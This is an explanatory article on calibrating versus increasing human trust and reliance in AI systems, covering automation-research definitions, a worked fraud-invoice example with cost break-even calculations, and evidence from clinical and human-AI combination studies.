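# Calibrating trust in AI systems versus increasing it

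## What do trust, reliance and reliability mean?

Trust calibration means trying to match a person's trust in an automated system to what the system can do, so that the person acts on its good outputs and rejects its bad ones. Trust enhancement means trying to increase that trust regardless of the system's record in the case at hand. The difference matters wherever people use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help them make decisions, but it is easy to miss because a call to "build trust in AI" can mean either. The ideas are older than today's AI and come from research on autopilots, ships and industrial plants.

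Suppose a traveller abroad asks a chatbot how to tell a waiter in Portuguese that she has a peanut allergy, and when the last ferry leaves on Sunday. The Portuguese sentence is correct, but the ferry time is an hour too late because it comes from an outdated timetable. Both answers arrive within seconds in the same fluent prose, and she has to act on both. If she believes everything the chatbot says, she will miss the ferry, but if she believes none of it, she will have no way to tell the waiter about her allergy. She would do best to use the sentence and check the ferry time.

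### Trust as an attitude, reliance as an act

In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See defined trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person reach their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Many later AI researchers have adopted this definition. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller point out in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (2023) that nobody needs trust where the outcome is certain or where nothing depends on it. The traveller needs it because she cannot see the current timetable and will be stranded if the chatbot is wrong.

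Lee and See defined trust as an attitude. Some psychologists had defined it as an expectation, and other researchers as the state of being at risk. The most popular definition at the time, published by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman in 1995, was a willingness to be vulnerable to another party. To separate these ideas, Lee and See used a scheme from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude, and reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's output. The traveller believes that the chatbot has been right all week, feels that she can count on it, intends to go by its ferry time, and then does so unless somebody at the hotel tells her otherwise.

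Reliability is how often a system's outputs are right in a stated kind of case. Trustworthiness is the broader question of whether the system merits trust. Lee and See sort the grounds for trusting automation into performance (what it does and how well), process (how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation) and purpose (why its designers built it, and whether people are using it as they intended). Reliability falls under performance. A chatbot that gave correct ferry times, but only for a company that had paid to be listed, would be reliable but not fully trustworthy for someone who wanted the cheapest crossing. Users can judge a system only by the trustworthiness they perceive. Wischnewski and colleagues call trust calibrated when a system's perceived trustworthiness matches its actual trustworthiness.

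Trust and reliance can differ because other things besides trust affect behaviour. An operator may trust an automatic controller but leave it off because engaging it would take more time or effort than the situation allows. People may also rely on a system they don't trust. Lee and See cite work by Victor Riley in which people relied on automation they knew to be faulty, provided they knew about the fault beforehand. The traveller may think little of the chatbot but still go by its ferry time late at night, when the ticket office is shut and there is nobody to ask.

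Self-confidence is one of the more important of these other influences. In the experiments that Lee and See review, operators who doubted their own skill tended to use the automatic controller, while those who rated themselves highly and the machine poorly tended to use manual control. When a car navigation aid made errors, trust in it and use of it fell more among drivers in a familiar city than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. In another experiment, people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that performed exactly as well as they did.

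Studies that compare attitude and behaviour directly also find that the two can differ. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2003 study by Dzindolet and colleagues in which participants rated some automated decision aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them. According to *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023), Bauhs and Cooke reported at a 1994 conference that information about an expert system helped users judge its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

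Scharowski and colleagues describe two studies that were both presented as measuring trust, although one counted how often people followed the machine's prediction and the other used a questionnaire. A rise in one of these measures is weak evidence of a rise in the other.

Some philosophers object to speaking of trust in machines. They hold that trust involves accepting that the other party could betray it, and that people merely rely on objects because objects cannot betray anyone. Lee and See concede that automation has no intentions of its own, but reply that it embodies its designers' intentions and that people often attribute motives to it anyway. This dispute matters little for calibration, because the traveller's expectation about the ferry can be too high or too low whether it is called trust or reliance.

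### Pilots and plant operators

Accidents made the subject urgent. Lee and See open with the pilots of an Airbus A320 who trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it flew the aircraft into a crash. On the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake by rejecting automated controllers, and so lost much of their potential benefit.

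In 1987 the psychologist Bonnie Muir proposed a model of trust between people and machines that treated too much trust and too little as the same kind of failure. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) summarizes her idea that trust is calibrated when it corresponds exactly to the system's objective capabilities and actual performance. Muir's recommendations to designers, listed in *How Much Trust is Enough?* (Beltrão, de Souza et al., 2026), don't favour more trust over less. She thought designers should help users perceive how trustworthy a system is, adjust the criteria by which they judge it, and divide the work between themselves and the machine. She also thought designers should correct trust where it is badly adjusted.

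Muir later tested the model with Neville Moray, using operators who ran a simulated pasteurization plant. Lee and See draw on these experiments, published in 1996, for several claims, including that an automated system's worst behaviour affects trust most and that a small unpredictable fault can damage trust more than a large constant one. FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the work, from 2021, and records it as failed because the new data did not follow the original patterns. The definitions do not depend on those results, but claims about how trust rises and falls are less secure where they rest on these experiments alone.

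The terms misuse and disuse come from a 1997 review by Parasuraman and Riley. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which leads people to monitor it poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse of automation. They added a third term, abuse, for when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effects on the people who must work alongside it, and they argued that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. Bender et al. (2025) still use the terms misuse and disuse to describe pilots who over-rely on systems such as the autopilot or neglect to use them. They list trust, workload, self-confidence and possibly age as influences on how pilots use these systems.

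Parasuraman and Riley traced much disuse to false alarms, which designers often cause by ignoring how rare the danger is. Suppose a fault is present in 1 of every 1,000 checks, and an alarm catches every fault but also sounds in 1% of the checks where nothing is wrong. In 1,000 checks it will sound about 11 times, and about 10 of those will be false alarms. The alarm is right in 99% of all checks, but only about one in eleven of its warnings is real. An operator who learns to ignore it is right that most of its warnings are false, but will still miss the fault when it occurs. A reliability figure therefore means little unless it specifies which cases it covers, such as all checks or only those where the alarm sounds.

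In 2004, Lee and See advised designers to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust." Mehrotra and colleagues note that interest in calibrating trust grew more slowly than interest in promoting it, and picked up sharply only in the decade to 2022. Beltrão and colleagues suggest this was because raising trust was the obvious way to get people to adopt new technology when it was struggling to find users.

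### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See describe the fit between trust and capability using three properties. The simplest is calibration, which is how closely a person's trust in the automation matches what it can do. On a graph with capability along the bottom and trust up the side, calibrated trust lies on the diagonal. Trust above the line is overtrust, which may lead to misuse, and trust below it is distrust, which may lead to disuse.

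Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. When resolution is poor, large changes in what the system can do produce only small changes in trust. Suppose the traveller's chatbot is right 95% of the time on everyday phrases and 55% of the time on ferry timetables, and she asks about each equally often. If she expects every answer to have a 75% chance of being right, her trust matches the chatbot's overall reliability but is off by 20 percentage points on each kind of question. She trusts it too little on phrases and too much on timetables, and raising or lowering her trust across the board can't correct both errors.

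Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular part of the system or a particular situation. Lee and See distinguish functional specificity, where trust follows the capability of each function and mode, from temporal specificity, where trust follows moment-to-moment changes in that capability. A traveller whose trust has high functional specificity trusts the chatbot's translations but checks its timetables. If that trust also has high temporal specificity, the traveller is more careful in the week the ferry company changes to its winter schedule.

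People can achieve functional specificity in their trust, at least in the laboratory. Lee and See cite two separate sets of experiments in which operators of a simulated plant lost trust in a faulty automatic controller but not in similar controllers that worked independently of it. Temporal specificity is harder because trust falls gradually after a fault and recovers gradually after a repair. Early impressions also persist, so when automation starts out unreliable and then improves, people trust it less than its later performance warrants.

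Part of the explanation is a feedback loop. People learn what a system can do mainly by using it, and they use it if they trust it. Someone who stops using an automatic pump controller no longer sees how it performs, so they have no chance to notice if it improves. Two operators who start with slightly different levels of trust can therefore end up with one running the pump fully automatically and the other fully manually. Lee and See also found no general level of reliability below which trust collapses; estimates ranged from 60% to 90%, depending on the system and the setting.

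### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over contrary evidence. Researchers divide the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong suggestion, and errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. A writer who accepts a spell-checker's false correction makes an error of commission, and one who overlooks a misspelling that the spell-checker passed makes an error of omission. The behaviour of the *Royal Majesty*'s crew fits the description of an error of omission. The concept has changed little in its application to AI. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* uses it for people who defer to a system's output even when they have contradictory evidence.

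Over-reliance is the outcome when a person accepts an output they should have rejected. Automation bias can cause it, but so can other things. In experiments that Lee and See review, people who had other tasks to do often missed failures in highly reliable automation, while people who only had to watch it caught almost all of them. Parasuraman and his colleagues found the same lapses in experienced pilots, and again when they made the faults rare. Giving participants ten minutes of manual control substantially improved their later detection of failures. Divided attention evidently explains some of what looks like excessive trust. Moray argued that an operator who weighs the time and effort of checking against the chance of a failure may monitor optimally and still miss some, so a single missed fault does not prove that anyone trusted too much.

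Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency: people reject an algorithm's advice, often after seeing it err, even when it outperforms the human alternative. Dzindolet and colleagues (2002), as discussed by Lee and See, found that people who expected automation to be perfect could stop using it once they saw that it wasn't. They also found that people were more willing to ignore an automated aid than a human one, even though the same people tended to say they preferred the automated one. Other researchers report algorithm appreciation, a preference for algorithmic over human judgment. Wischnewski and colleagues treat both as attitudes that users bring with them and that can raise or lower trust. The traveller can't work out from either attitude alone which of her two answers is wrong.

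### Two meanings of "calibration"

Calibration also has a meaning in machine learning, where it describes the model rather than its user. A model's confidence is calibrated if 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. Psychologists have long applied the same test to people's confidence in their own judgments. Trust calibration instead compares a user's trust in a system, and the reliance that results from that trust, with the system's reliability.

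A model's confidence can be calibrated even when a user's reliance on it is not, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose the chatbot internally assigns 55% confidence to its ferry times and is right 55% of the time, but the app never displays the figure. The model's confidence is calibrated, but the traveller can't see it and still walks to the harbour at the wrong time. Or suppose the chatbot says it is "95% sure" of everything, but after missing several ferries she has learned to check every ferry time it gives her while accepting every phrase. The model is badly overconfident about ferries, but her reliance matches its reliability fairly well.

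Calibrated confidence can also be useless to her. If the chatbot put 75% on every answer, whether about phrases or ferries, it would be perfectly calibrated, because three quarters of its answers are right. But the figure wouldn't help her decide which answers to check.

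## How does calibrating reliance differ from raising it?

Raising reliance on an AI system always means getting people to rely on it more, while calibrating reliance may mean getting them to rely on it more, less, or just as much but in different cases. An invented example shows how much the choice of cases can matter.

### One hundred invoices

An accounts clerk has to decide whether each of 100 invoices is fraudulent. She gives an initial answer, sees an AI system's answer, and then gives her final answer. The AI is right about 80 of the invoices, and the clerk's initial answer is right for 70. Both are right about 60 and both are wrong about 10, so they disagree about the other 30. Because an invoice is either fraudulent or not, one of them is right in each disagreement. The AI is right in 20 of these and the clerk in 10.

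The AI learned from the firm's past invoices, and it is right mostly in familiar cases. When it disagrees with a person about an invoice from a long-standing supplier, it is right 18 times and wrong 2 times, but with new suppliers it is right only 2 times and wrong 8 times.

| Cases | Number | AI right | Clerk right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree, both right | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Agree, both wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
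| Disagree, familiar | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Disagree, unfamiliar | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 70 |

Suppose two clerks, Paul and Ruth, both have this record, and each adopts the AI's answer in 20 of the 30 disagreements. Paul chooses his 20 at random. The AI is right in two thirds of the disagreements, so he can expect 13.3 right answers from the 20 he takes from the AI and 3.3 from the 10 where he keeps his own. Adding the 60 cases that he and the AI both had right, he gets about 77. Ruth follows the AI in every familiar case and never in an unfamiliar one. She gets 18 right answers from the AI and 8 of her own, which with the same 60 makes 86.

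Ruth and Paul both have a reliance level of 67%, meaning that when they disagree with the system, they adopt its answer 67% of the time. Ruth gets about nine more decisions right entirely because of which answers she adopts. If their manager told them to follow the AI every time, they would each get 80 right, which is about three more than Paul gets now and six fewer than Ruth does.

At this reliance level, a clerk can score from 70 to 90, and Ruth scores 86. A clerk would get 90 by adopting exactly the 20 answers where the AI is right and the clerk is wrong. A clerk who adopted all 10 of the answers where the AI is wrong and the clerk is right, and only 10 of the 20 where the AI is right, would get 70, the same as without the AI. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) contains a similar calculation for an AI that is right in 66.7%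 of cases and a person who follows it in 66.7% of cases. The person could score anywhere from 33.3%, by overriding only right recommendations, to 100%, by overriding only wrong ones. That range is wider than the clerks' because the calculation counts every recommendation, so the person can override the AI even where both would have been right.

Someone who always follows the AI gets 80 right, which is better than 70, but she also repeats all 20 of its mistakes. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes such a person as merely complying with the system. Her performance would fall if the AI became less accurate. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares people with an ideal decision-maker who relies on the AI as often as they do, in order to separate the amount of reliance from its quality.

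### Warranted trust

Ruth's reliance fits the AI's record, but the figures don't show why she relies on it. She may have watched its results for a year. Or she may rely on it for suppliers she knows because she feels at ease with them, and the AI happens to do well there. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, use this difference to define warranted trust. They treat trust as relative to a "contract", meaning whatever the user expects the AI to do, such as classify invoices correctly. An AI is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can fulfil that contract. Trust is warranted if the AI's trustworthiness causes it, so that making the system better or worse would change how far people trust it.

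One example of unwarranted trust is a user who trusts an AI because of its polished interface. Developers with large budgets tend to produce both good interfaces and accurate models, so the two often go together, but polish doesn't make a model accurate. If the model got worse behind the same interface, this user would trust it as much as before, so her trust is unwarranted even while the model works well.

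Jacovi and colleagues propose an experiment to detect this. Researchers measure people's trust in a system, change its real quality (for instance, by handicapping it or replacing it with one that is always right), and measure trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted. Ruth would fail this test if an update made the AI bad at familiar invoices and she kept following it on those invoices after its mistakes were discovered.

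Warranted trust can come from the system's reasoning or from its results. A patient may trust a doctor who cites respected studies, or one with a long history of correct diagnoses. To base trust on reasoning, the user needs some idea of what good reasoning about the task looks like, so a layperson may gain nothing from a model simple enough for an expert to follow. Trust based on results requires test cases that resemble the ones the user will meet. If the firm had tested its AI only on invoices from long-standing suppliers, even an excellent score would give Ruth little reason to trust it on invoices from new suppliers.

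Jacovi and colleagues also consider a model that is right half the time on a two-way question, which is no better than chance. A user can still trust it on certain kinds of case if an explanation reveals that it does well on them. They conclude that trust in a model's correctness depends on whether the user can see what distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. In the invoice example, Ruth uses the age of the supplier relationship, which distinguishes them fairly well, while Paul ignores it.

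*How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (Ferrario and Loi, 2022) points out a gap in the definition. Trust and trustworthiness both come in degrees, and showing that trustworthiness causes trust doesn't establish how much trust is right. Suppose an AI's accuracy drops from 95% to 60%, and a clerk who expected it to be right 99% of the time now expects 90%. Her trust responded to the change, so it is at least partly warranted, but it is still much too high. Calibration also requires the level of trust to match the level of trustworthiness.

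### What a rise in trust leaves open

Suppose a developer adds explanations to the invoice system and reports that clerks' average trust has risen from 4 to 5 on a seven-point scale. This would be good if the clerks had stopped ignoring the AI on familiar invoices, but harmful if they had started following it on unfamiliar ones. Either change could produce the higher ratings, which contain no information about when the AI was right.

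Wischnewski and colleagues' survey of research on trust calibration included only studies that measured trust in some form, established how capable the system was, and related the two. Studies that only compared trust with and without an explanation did not qualify. The survey also excluded preprints, theses, qualitative work and simulations without human participants. Searches up to November 2022 found over 1,000 papers, of which 96 qualified.

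Only two of the 96 papers were about medicine. Many of the health papers the reviewers screened had tried to increase users' trust regardless of what the system could do. The reviewers suggest this may be because users in that field generally trust automated systems too little. If so, higher trust might often be an improvement, but these studies could not confirm it. Researchers on automated driving had tried much more often to measure and reduce unwarranted trust.

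In the studies that qualified, researchers most often checked whether people trusted a more reliable system more than a less reliable one. Wischnewski and colleagues object that this is only a relative measure, since people may trust the worse system less and still trust it far too much. Ferrario and Loi raise the same difficulty about warranted trust. Only 18 papers compared people's behaviour with ideal reliance.

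The survey also found no field studies. Sixty-one studies took place in laboratories and 40 online (some papers reported more than one), and few recruited experts, even for specialist tasks such as screening baggage. The results come mostly from people who were new to the task and had little to lose, so they are weak evidence about clerks or doctors who use the same system every day.

Wischnewski and colleagues classify attempts to calibrate trust along four dimensions, one of which is timing. Designers can inform people about a system before or after they use it, or give them cues while they are using it. In a driving study they cite, by Khastgir and colleagues, telling people beforehand what an automated vehicle could and couldn't do raised their trust in both more and less capable vehicles, and reduced accidents with the less capable ones. A trust rating alone would have shown the increase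 in trust but not the drop in accidents that made it welcome.

Some interventions give everyone the same information, while others adapt to the user. Okamura and Yamada built an adaptive system that showed a cue only when a person relied on it while its accuracy was low, or failed to rely on it while its accuracy was high. People who received these cues did better than people who always saw information about its performance. Interventions also differ in whether they describe a system's performance or its inner process. Someone who learns how a system reached its answer still has to work out whether the answer is likely to be right, and some users can do this better than others.

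The remaining dimension separates warranted from unwarranted changes in trust. A good reputation or a human-like manner can increase trust in a system without making it more reliable. Wischnewski and colleagues don't say whether it is ever acceptable to use such influences, but they note that designers can't always avoid them, since a robot has a body and a product has a brand. Jacovi and colleagues are stricter and say that researchers should test for unwarranted trust and minimize it.

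### Who wants more trust

Much of the research on explainable AI, which develops methods for showing how a system reached its output, has aimed to increase trust. Ferrario and Loi list some of the verbs researchers have used for the effect of explanations on trust, including "engender", "increase", "generate", "gain" and "build". One motive is to get people to use AI systems. Ferrario and Loi quote Bjerring and Busch, who expect people to be more likely to trust a system and act on its prediction if someone can explain the reasons for the prediction. Trust can also save work. On the account Ferrario and Loi favour, trusting a system means relying on it with little or no monitoring, and a doctor who doesn't have to check every result has more time for her patients.

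A patient depends on the doctor and the AI together, and part of the reason to trust the pair is that the doctor will catch some of the AI's errors. Ferrario and Loi therefore argue that the public can trust AI only if it trusts the users of AI not to trust the AI completely. They think explanations may help to justify the public's trust in the pair, but doubt that explanations contribute to the doctor's own trust in the AI.

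*The Importance of Distrust in AI* (Peters and Visser, 2023) identifies both goals in the influential work that introduced LIME, an early and popular method for explaining a model's predictions. The LIME researchers pointed out that explanations can show a user when not to trust a prediction, and gave an example in which an explanation exposed faulty grounds for one. But they described the general benefit as "getting humans to trust and use machine learning effectively", provided that the explanations were faithful and intelligible. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023) describes the same imbalance in much of the field, which concentrates on preventing disuse and neglects overtrust.

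The European Union's 2019 *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* belong less clearly in this group. They set seven requirements, including human oversight, technical robustness and transparency. According to *Keep Trusting*, they inspired the EU's 2021 proposal for an AI Act. Peters and Visser say that guidelines like these mainly aim to ensure trustworthiness in order to increase users' trust. Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025), in *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, see an unstated assumption that people will trust a system, and become enthusiastic customers, once it meets every item on the list. But Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026), in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, point out that the guidelines concern the trustworthiness of systems, which is separate from users' attitudes.

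The requirements themselves are compatible with calibration. If they make a system more reliable and people trust it more as a result, the increase is warranted. They don't guarantee that result, because trust also depends on factors such as the user's expertise and personality, so some people will distrust a system that meets every requirement and others will trust one that meets none.

### Who wants calibrated trust

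Wischnewski and colleagues reject higher trust as a goal in itself, and their first recommendation to designers is not to try merely to increase it. Lee and See gave essentially the same advice in 2004. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) emphasizes whether users can tell when to rely on an AI and when to override it. It recommends that evaluations include objective performance and recovery from errors as well as ratings of trust and confidence.

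Haritz and colleagues want schools to make calibrated trust an explicit aim of teaching machine learning. They cite evidence that people who know more about AI tend to trust an opaque system less, while people who see more practical value in AI tend to rely on it more. If pupils trusted a system less after learning about AI, a school that wanted only to raise trust would have to count that as a failure, whereas a school that wanted to calibrate trust would need to know whether the pupils had trusted the system too much beforehand.

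Jacovi and colleagues similarly argue that explanations should make a system more trustworthy, increase trust in a trustworthy system, or increase distrust in an untrustworthy one. Distrust is warranted when it results from the system's inability to do what the user expects, and developers should want users to have such distrust.

### The case for distrust

Peters and Visser argue that users need distrust as well as trust, because lowering trust only makes people rely less overall. If Paul became more suspicious of the AI and adopted 10 of its answers at random instead of 20, he would accept fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, and his expected score would fall from about 77 to about 73. He needs a way to identify reasons for rejecting particular answers.

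Peters and Visser draw on Lewicki and colleagues (1998), who treat trust (expecting benefit) and distrust (expecting harm) as separate attitudes. A person can have a lot of both, and will then use what another party offers while watching closely for trouble. Peters and Visser think users should approach AI this way, since even the best systems make mistakes.

Peters and Visser draw part of their evidence from a questionnaire that researchers often use to measure trust in automation. Five of its 12 statements are about distrust, and researchers usually reverse the scores for these and combine all 12 into a single trust score. When Spain and colleagues analysed the answers, they found that trust and distrust were two related but separate factors. Peters and Visser also cite experiments in which distrust improved people's memory or creativity, and one in which people in a trusting frame of mind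 accepted more misinformation.

This evidence is suggestive at best. The experiments on memory and creativity come from general psychology, not studies of AI advice. Peters and Visser themselves cite the psychologist Vaske, who found that work on the two-dimensional view mostly repeats common-sense assumptions without testing them. Ruth's behaviour could equally be explained without a separate attitude of distrust, by saying that her trust has high specificity. She trusts the AI with long-standing suppliers but not with new ones.

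The distinction may matter more for measurement. Suppose a chatbot starts to flag statements that may be false, and its users become more watchful and catch more errors. Peters and Visser point out that the users' trust might fall, stay the same, or rise because they can now check what they are told. A researcher who measured only trust could miss the improvement or mistake it for a failure.

Paaßen and colleagues use "healthy distrust" in a broader sense. They imagine a health insurer that uses an AI system to estimate customers' risk of illness, and raises premiums or refuses cover based on its scores. Even if independent agencies have certified the system, a customer may have good reason to distrust it, because the insurer earns more when the scores are too high, because she can't see how the system works, or because she thinks no machine should make such a decision. They think her distrust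 can be justified even if the insurer doesn't overcharge anyone. They want people to cultivate such distrust because it protects their autonomy and lets them question whether an organisation should automate a decision at all.

This goal differs from calibrating reliance to reliability. Ruth and her firm both want to catch fraud, so she only needs to know when the AI is right. The customer's interests conflict with the insurer's, and an accurate score could hurt her as much as an inaccurate one. A defender of calibration could answer that trust should match a system's purpose as well as its performance, so a customer who distrusts a system built to overcharge her is well calibrated. That defense is harder to make if the insurer is honest. Jacovi and colleagues would have to call her distrust unwarranted, because no failing in the system causes it. Paaßen and colleagues would still call it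 justified, because she can't know that the insurer is honest and its incentives give her reason to doubt it.

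## When does raising reliance help, and when does it harm?

Raising people's reliance on an AI system helps if enough of the extra answers they accept are right to outweigh the harm from the wrong ones. The share that must be right depends on how harmful it is to accept a wrong answer compared with rejecting a right one, and we can calculate it exactly for the hundred invoices.

### The break-even point

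Suppose a clerk adopts the AI's answer in a share q of her 30 disagreements with it, whatever kind of invoice she is looking at. Paul does this with q = 2/3. The AI is right in 20 of the disagreements, so she can expect 20q right answers from it, and she keeps 10(1 − q) of the 10 that she had right herself. Adding the 60 invoices that she and the AI both get right, her total is

60 + 20q + 10(1 − q) = 70 + 10q.

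The total rises steadily from 70, if she ignores the AI, to 80, if she always follows it. The 10 multiplying q is the AI's score minus hers. If she got 90 invoices right on her own, her total would be 90 − 10q, so she would do worse the more she followed the AI.

This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. Suppose instead that the AI errs mostly by passing fraudulent invoices, which cost the firm $5,000 each, while the clerk errs mostly by holding up genuine ones, which cost $1,000 each in late fees. Giving up her own right answer for the AI's wrong one (a wrong acceptance) then costs about five times as much as keeping her wrong answer when the AI is right (a wrong rejection). Call this ratio c, and count each wrong rejection as a loss of 1. Leaving aside the 10 invoices that both get wrong, which q doesn't affect, her expected loss is

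10qc + 20(1 − q) = 20 + (10c − 20)q.

Raising q reduces the loss only if c is below 2. At this firm c is 5, so the clerk loses money by following the AI more often at random, even though it is more accurate than she is.

The threshold of 2 comes from the AI's odds of being right when it and the clerk disagree, which are 20 to 10. More reliance helps only if those odds are higher than c. The odds are 18 to 2 for long-standing suppliers, so the threshold is 9, and 2 to 8 for new suppliers, so the threshold is 0.25. A manager who urges the clerks to follow the AI more will therefore save the firm money on invoices from long-standing suppliers and lose it on invoices from new ones. Even if all mistakes cost the same, a clerk who goes from never following the AI to always following it gains 16 right decisions with long-standing suppliers and loses 6 with new ones.

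The table gives the expected loss for three clerks: one who never follows the AI, one who always does, and Ruth, who follows it only on familiar invoices.

| Cost ratio c | Never follows | Always follows | Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 | 2 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 4 |
| 5 | 20 | 50 | 12 |
| 10 | 20 | 100 | 22 |

Ruth does best when c is between 0.25 and 9. Below that range, wrong acceptances do so little harm that the clerk may as well follow the AI on every invoice. Above it, they do so much harm that she should ignore the AI even on familiar invoices.

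The condition also assumes that the extra answers people accept are typical of their disagreements with the AI. That is true of Paul, who picks at random. Ruth already follows the AI on every familiar invoice, so any extra answers she accepts must come from new suppliers, where the AI is usually wrong when she disagrees with it. The same campaign could help Paul and harm Ruth, and a manager who knew only that both have a reliance level of 67% could not predict the difference.

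### The case for raising reliance

People often reject advice that would have improved their decisions. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) reported that forecasters often choose a human forecaster over a statistical algorithm that predicts better. Seeing the algorithm perform made people more averse to it, even when they saw it outperform the human. The researchers' explanation is that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake. Someone who reacts this way loses confidence in the algorithm after an error that may barely have changed its odds of being right.

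In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), the same researchers tested a remedy. Participants with a financial stake in their accuracy chose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm. They were more willing to use the algorithm if they could modify it, even slightly. That should improve the average forecast where the algorithm outperforms the forecaster. But people may like having some control over a bad algorithm just as much, so letting them modify algorithms could also increase their use of algorithms they should ignore.

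More recent evidence suggests that people still reject a lot of good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the American public with a sample from the US Military Academy at West Point. In rounds easy enough for participants to check the answer by eye, the public failed to follow correct algorithmic advice 45.1% of the time and the West Point sample 44.4%. The study counts every such failure as algorithm aversion, though some participants may simply have misjudged the picture.

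To show aversion to algorithms in particular, researchers have to compare algorithmic advice with human advice. In one such experiment, in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, participants took longer to accept algorithmic advice but accepted it about as often. *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment* summarizes other experiments that found algorithm appreciation instead. Algorithm aversion is therefore a good reason to raise reliance only for groups of users in which researchers have observed it.

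In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 US physicians to diagnose written cases with either their usual reference sources or those sources plus GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model. Each physician had an hour for up to six cases. The cases described real patients but had never been published, so they could not have been in GPT-4's training data. Graders who did not know each physician's group scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

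The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. The researchers also ran GPT-4 alone on the cases three times, and its median score was 92%. Physicians who submitted those answers unchanged would have had a higher median score than either group.

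The trial doesn't establish that the physicians rejected good advice. They wrote their own prompts, while the researchers had refined theirs over several rounds before running the model alone. Some physicians may never have seen answers as good as the ones that scored 92%, and telling them to accept more of the answers they did see would not have closed the gap. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) notes that the trial did not measure why the model's advantage disappeared. Goh and colleagues also warn against using the model for diagnosis without a physician, because clinicians had selected and summarized the information in each case beforehand.

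Physicians have done better with language models in later trials. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial completed by 58 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had first been trained to use language models. Those with access to a model scored 71.4% on average, and those without it scored 42.6%. Because everyone was trained, the trial can't show how much of the benefit came from the training. The unaided physicians also scored far lower than those in Goh's trial, which may have left more room for improvement. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites another trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance on patient-care tasks. In the Pakistan trial, however, the model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians using it.

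The same pattern appears beyond medicine. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). When the AI alone did better than the people alone, the combination did worse than the AI (g = −0.54).

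In one experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time and people alone 55%. People working with the AI reached 69%, which is 14 points better than people alone but 4 points worse than if they had always accepted the AI's answer.

Most of those experiments predate the widespread use of generative AI, so Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for experiments with generative systems. They used AI agents to find papers and extract results, collecting 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure rests on much less evidence, because only 171 of the effect sizes came from experiments that had tested the AI alone. The researchers checked samples of just 30 papers by hand at each stage,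 and they acknowledge that the agents may have missed studies or misread statistics. Still, the findings match those of the earlier analysis, which used an almost entirely separate set of experiments.

Breast screening provides stronger evidence that an organization can benefit from relying on AI. Sánchez describes the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading of their mammograms or to standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and reduced the radiologists' workload by 44%. The researchers also counted cancers that surfaced between screening rounds, as missed cancers often do. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group, so the workload fell without an increase in missed cancers. The trial did not measure deaths from breast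 cancer or the number of women who received unnecessary treatment.

Together, these results make a serious case that users should accept all of an AI's answers if it is more accurate than they are, they can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones, and all mistakes are equally harmful. Under those conditions, overriding the AI does more harm than good on average, and users' confidence in a particular case is no evidence that it is an exception.

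### How far a good average goes

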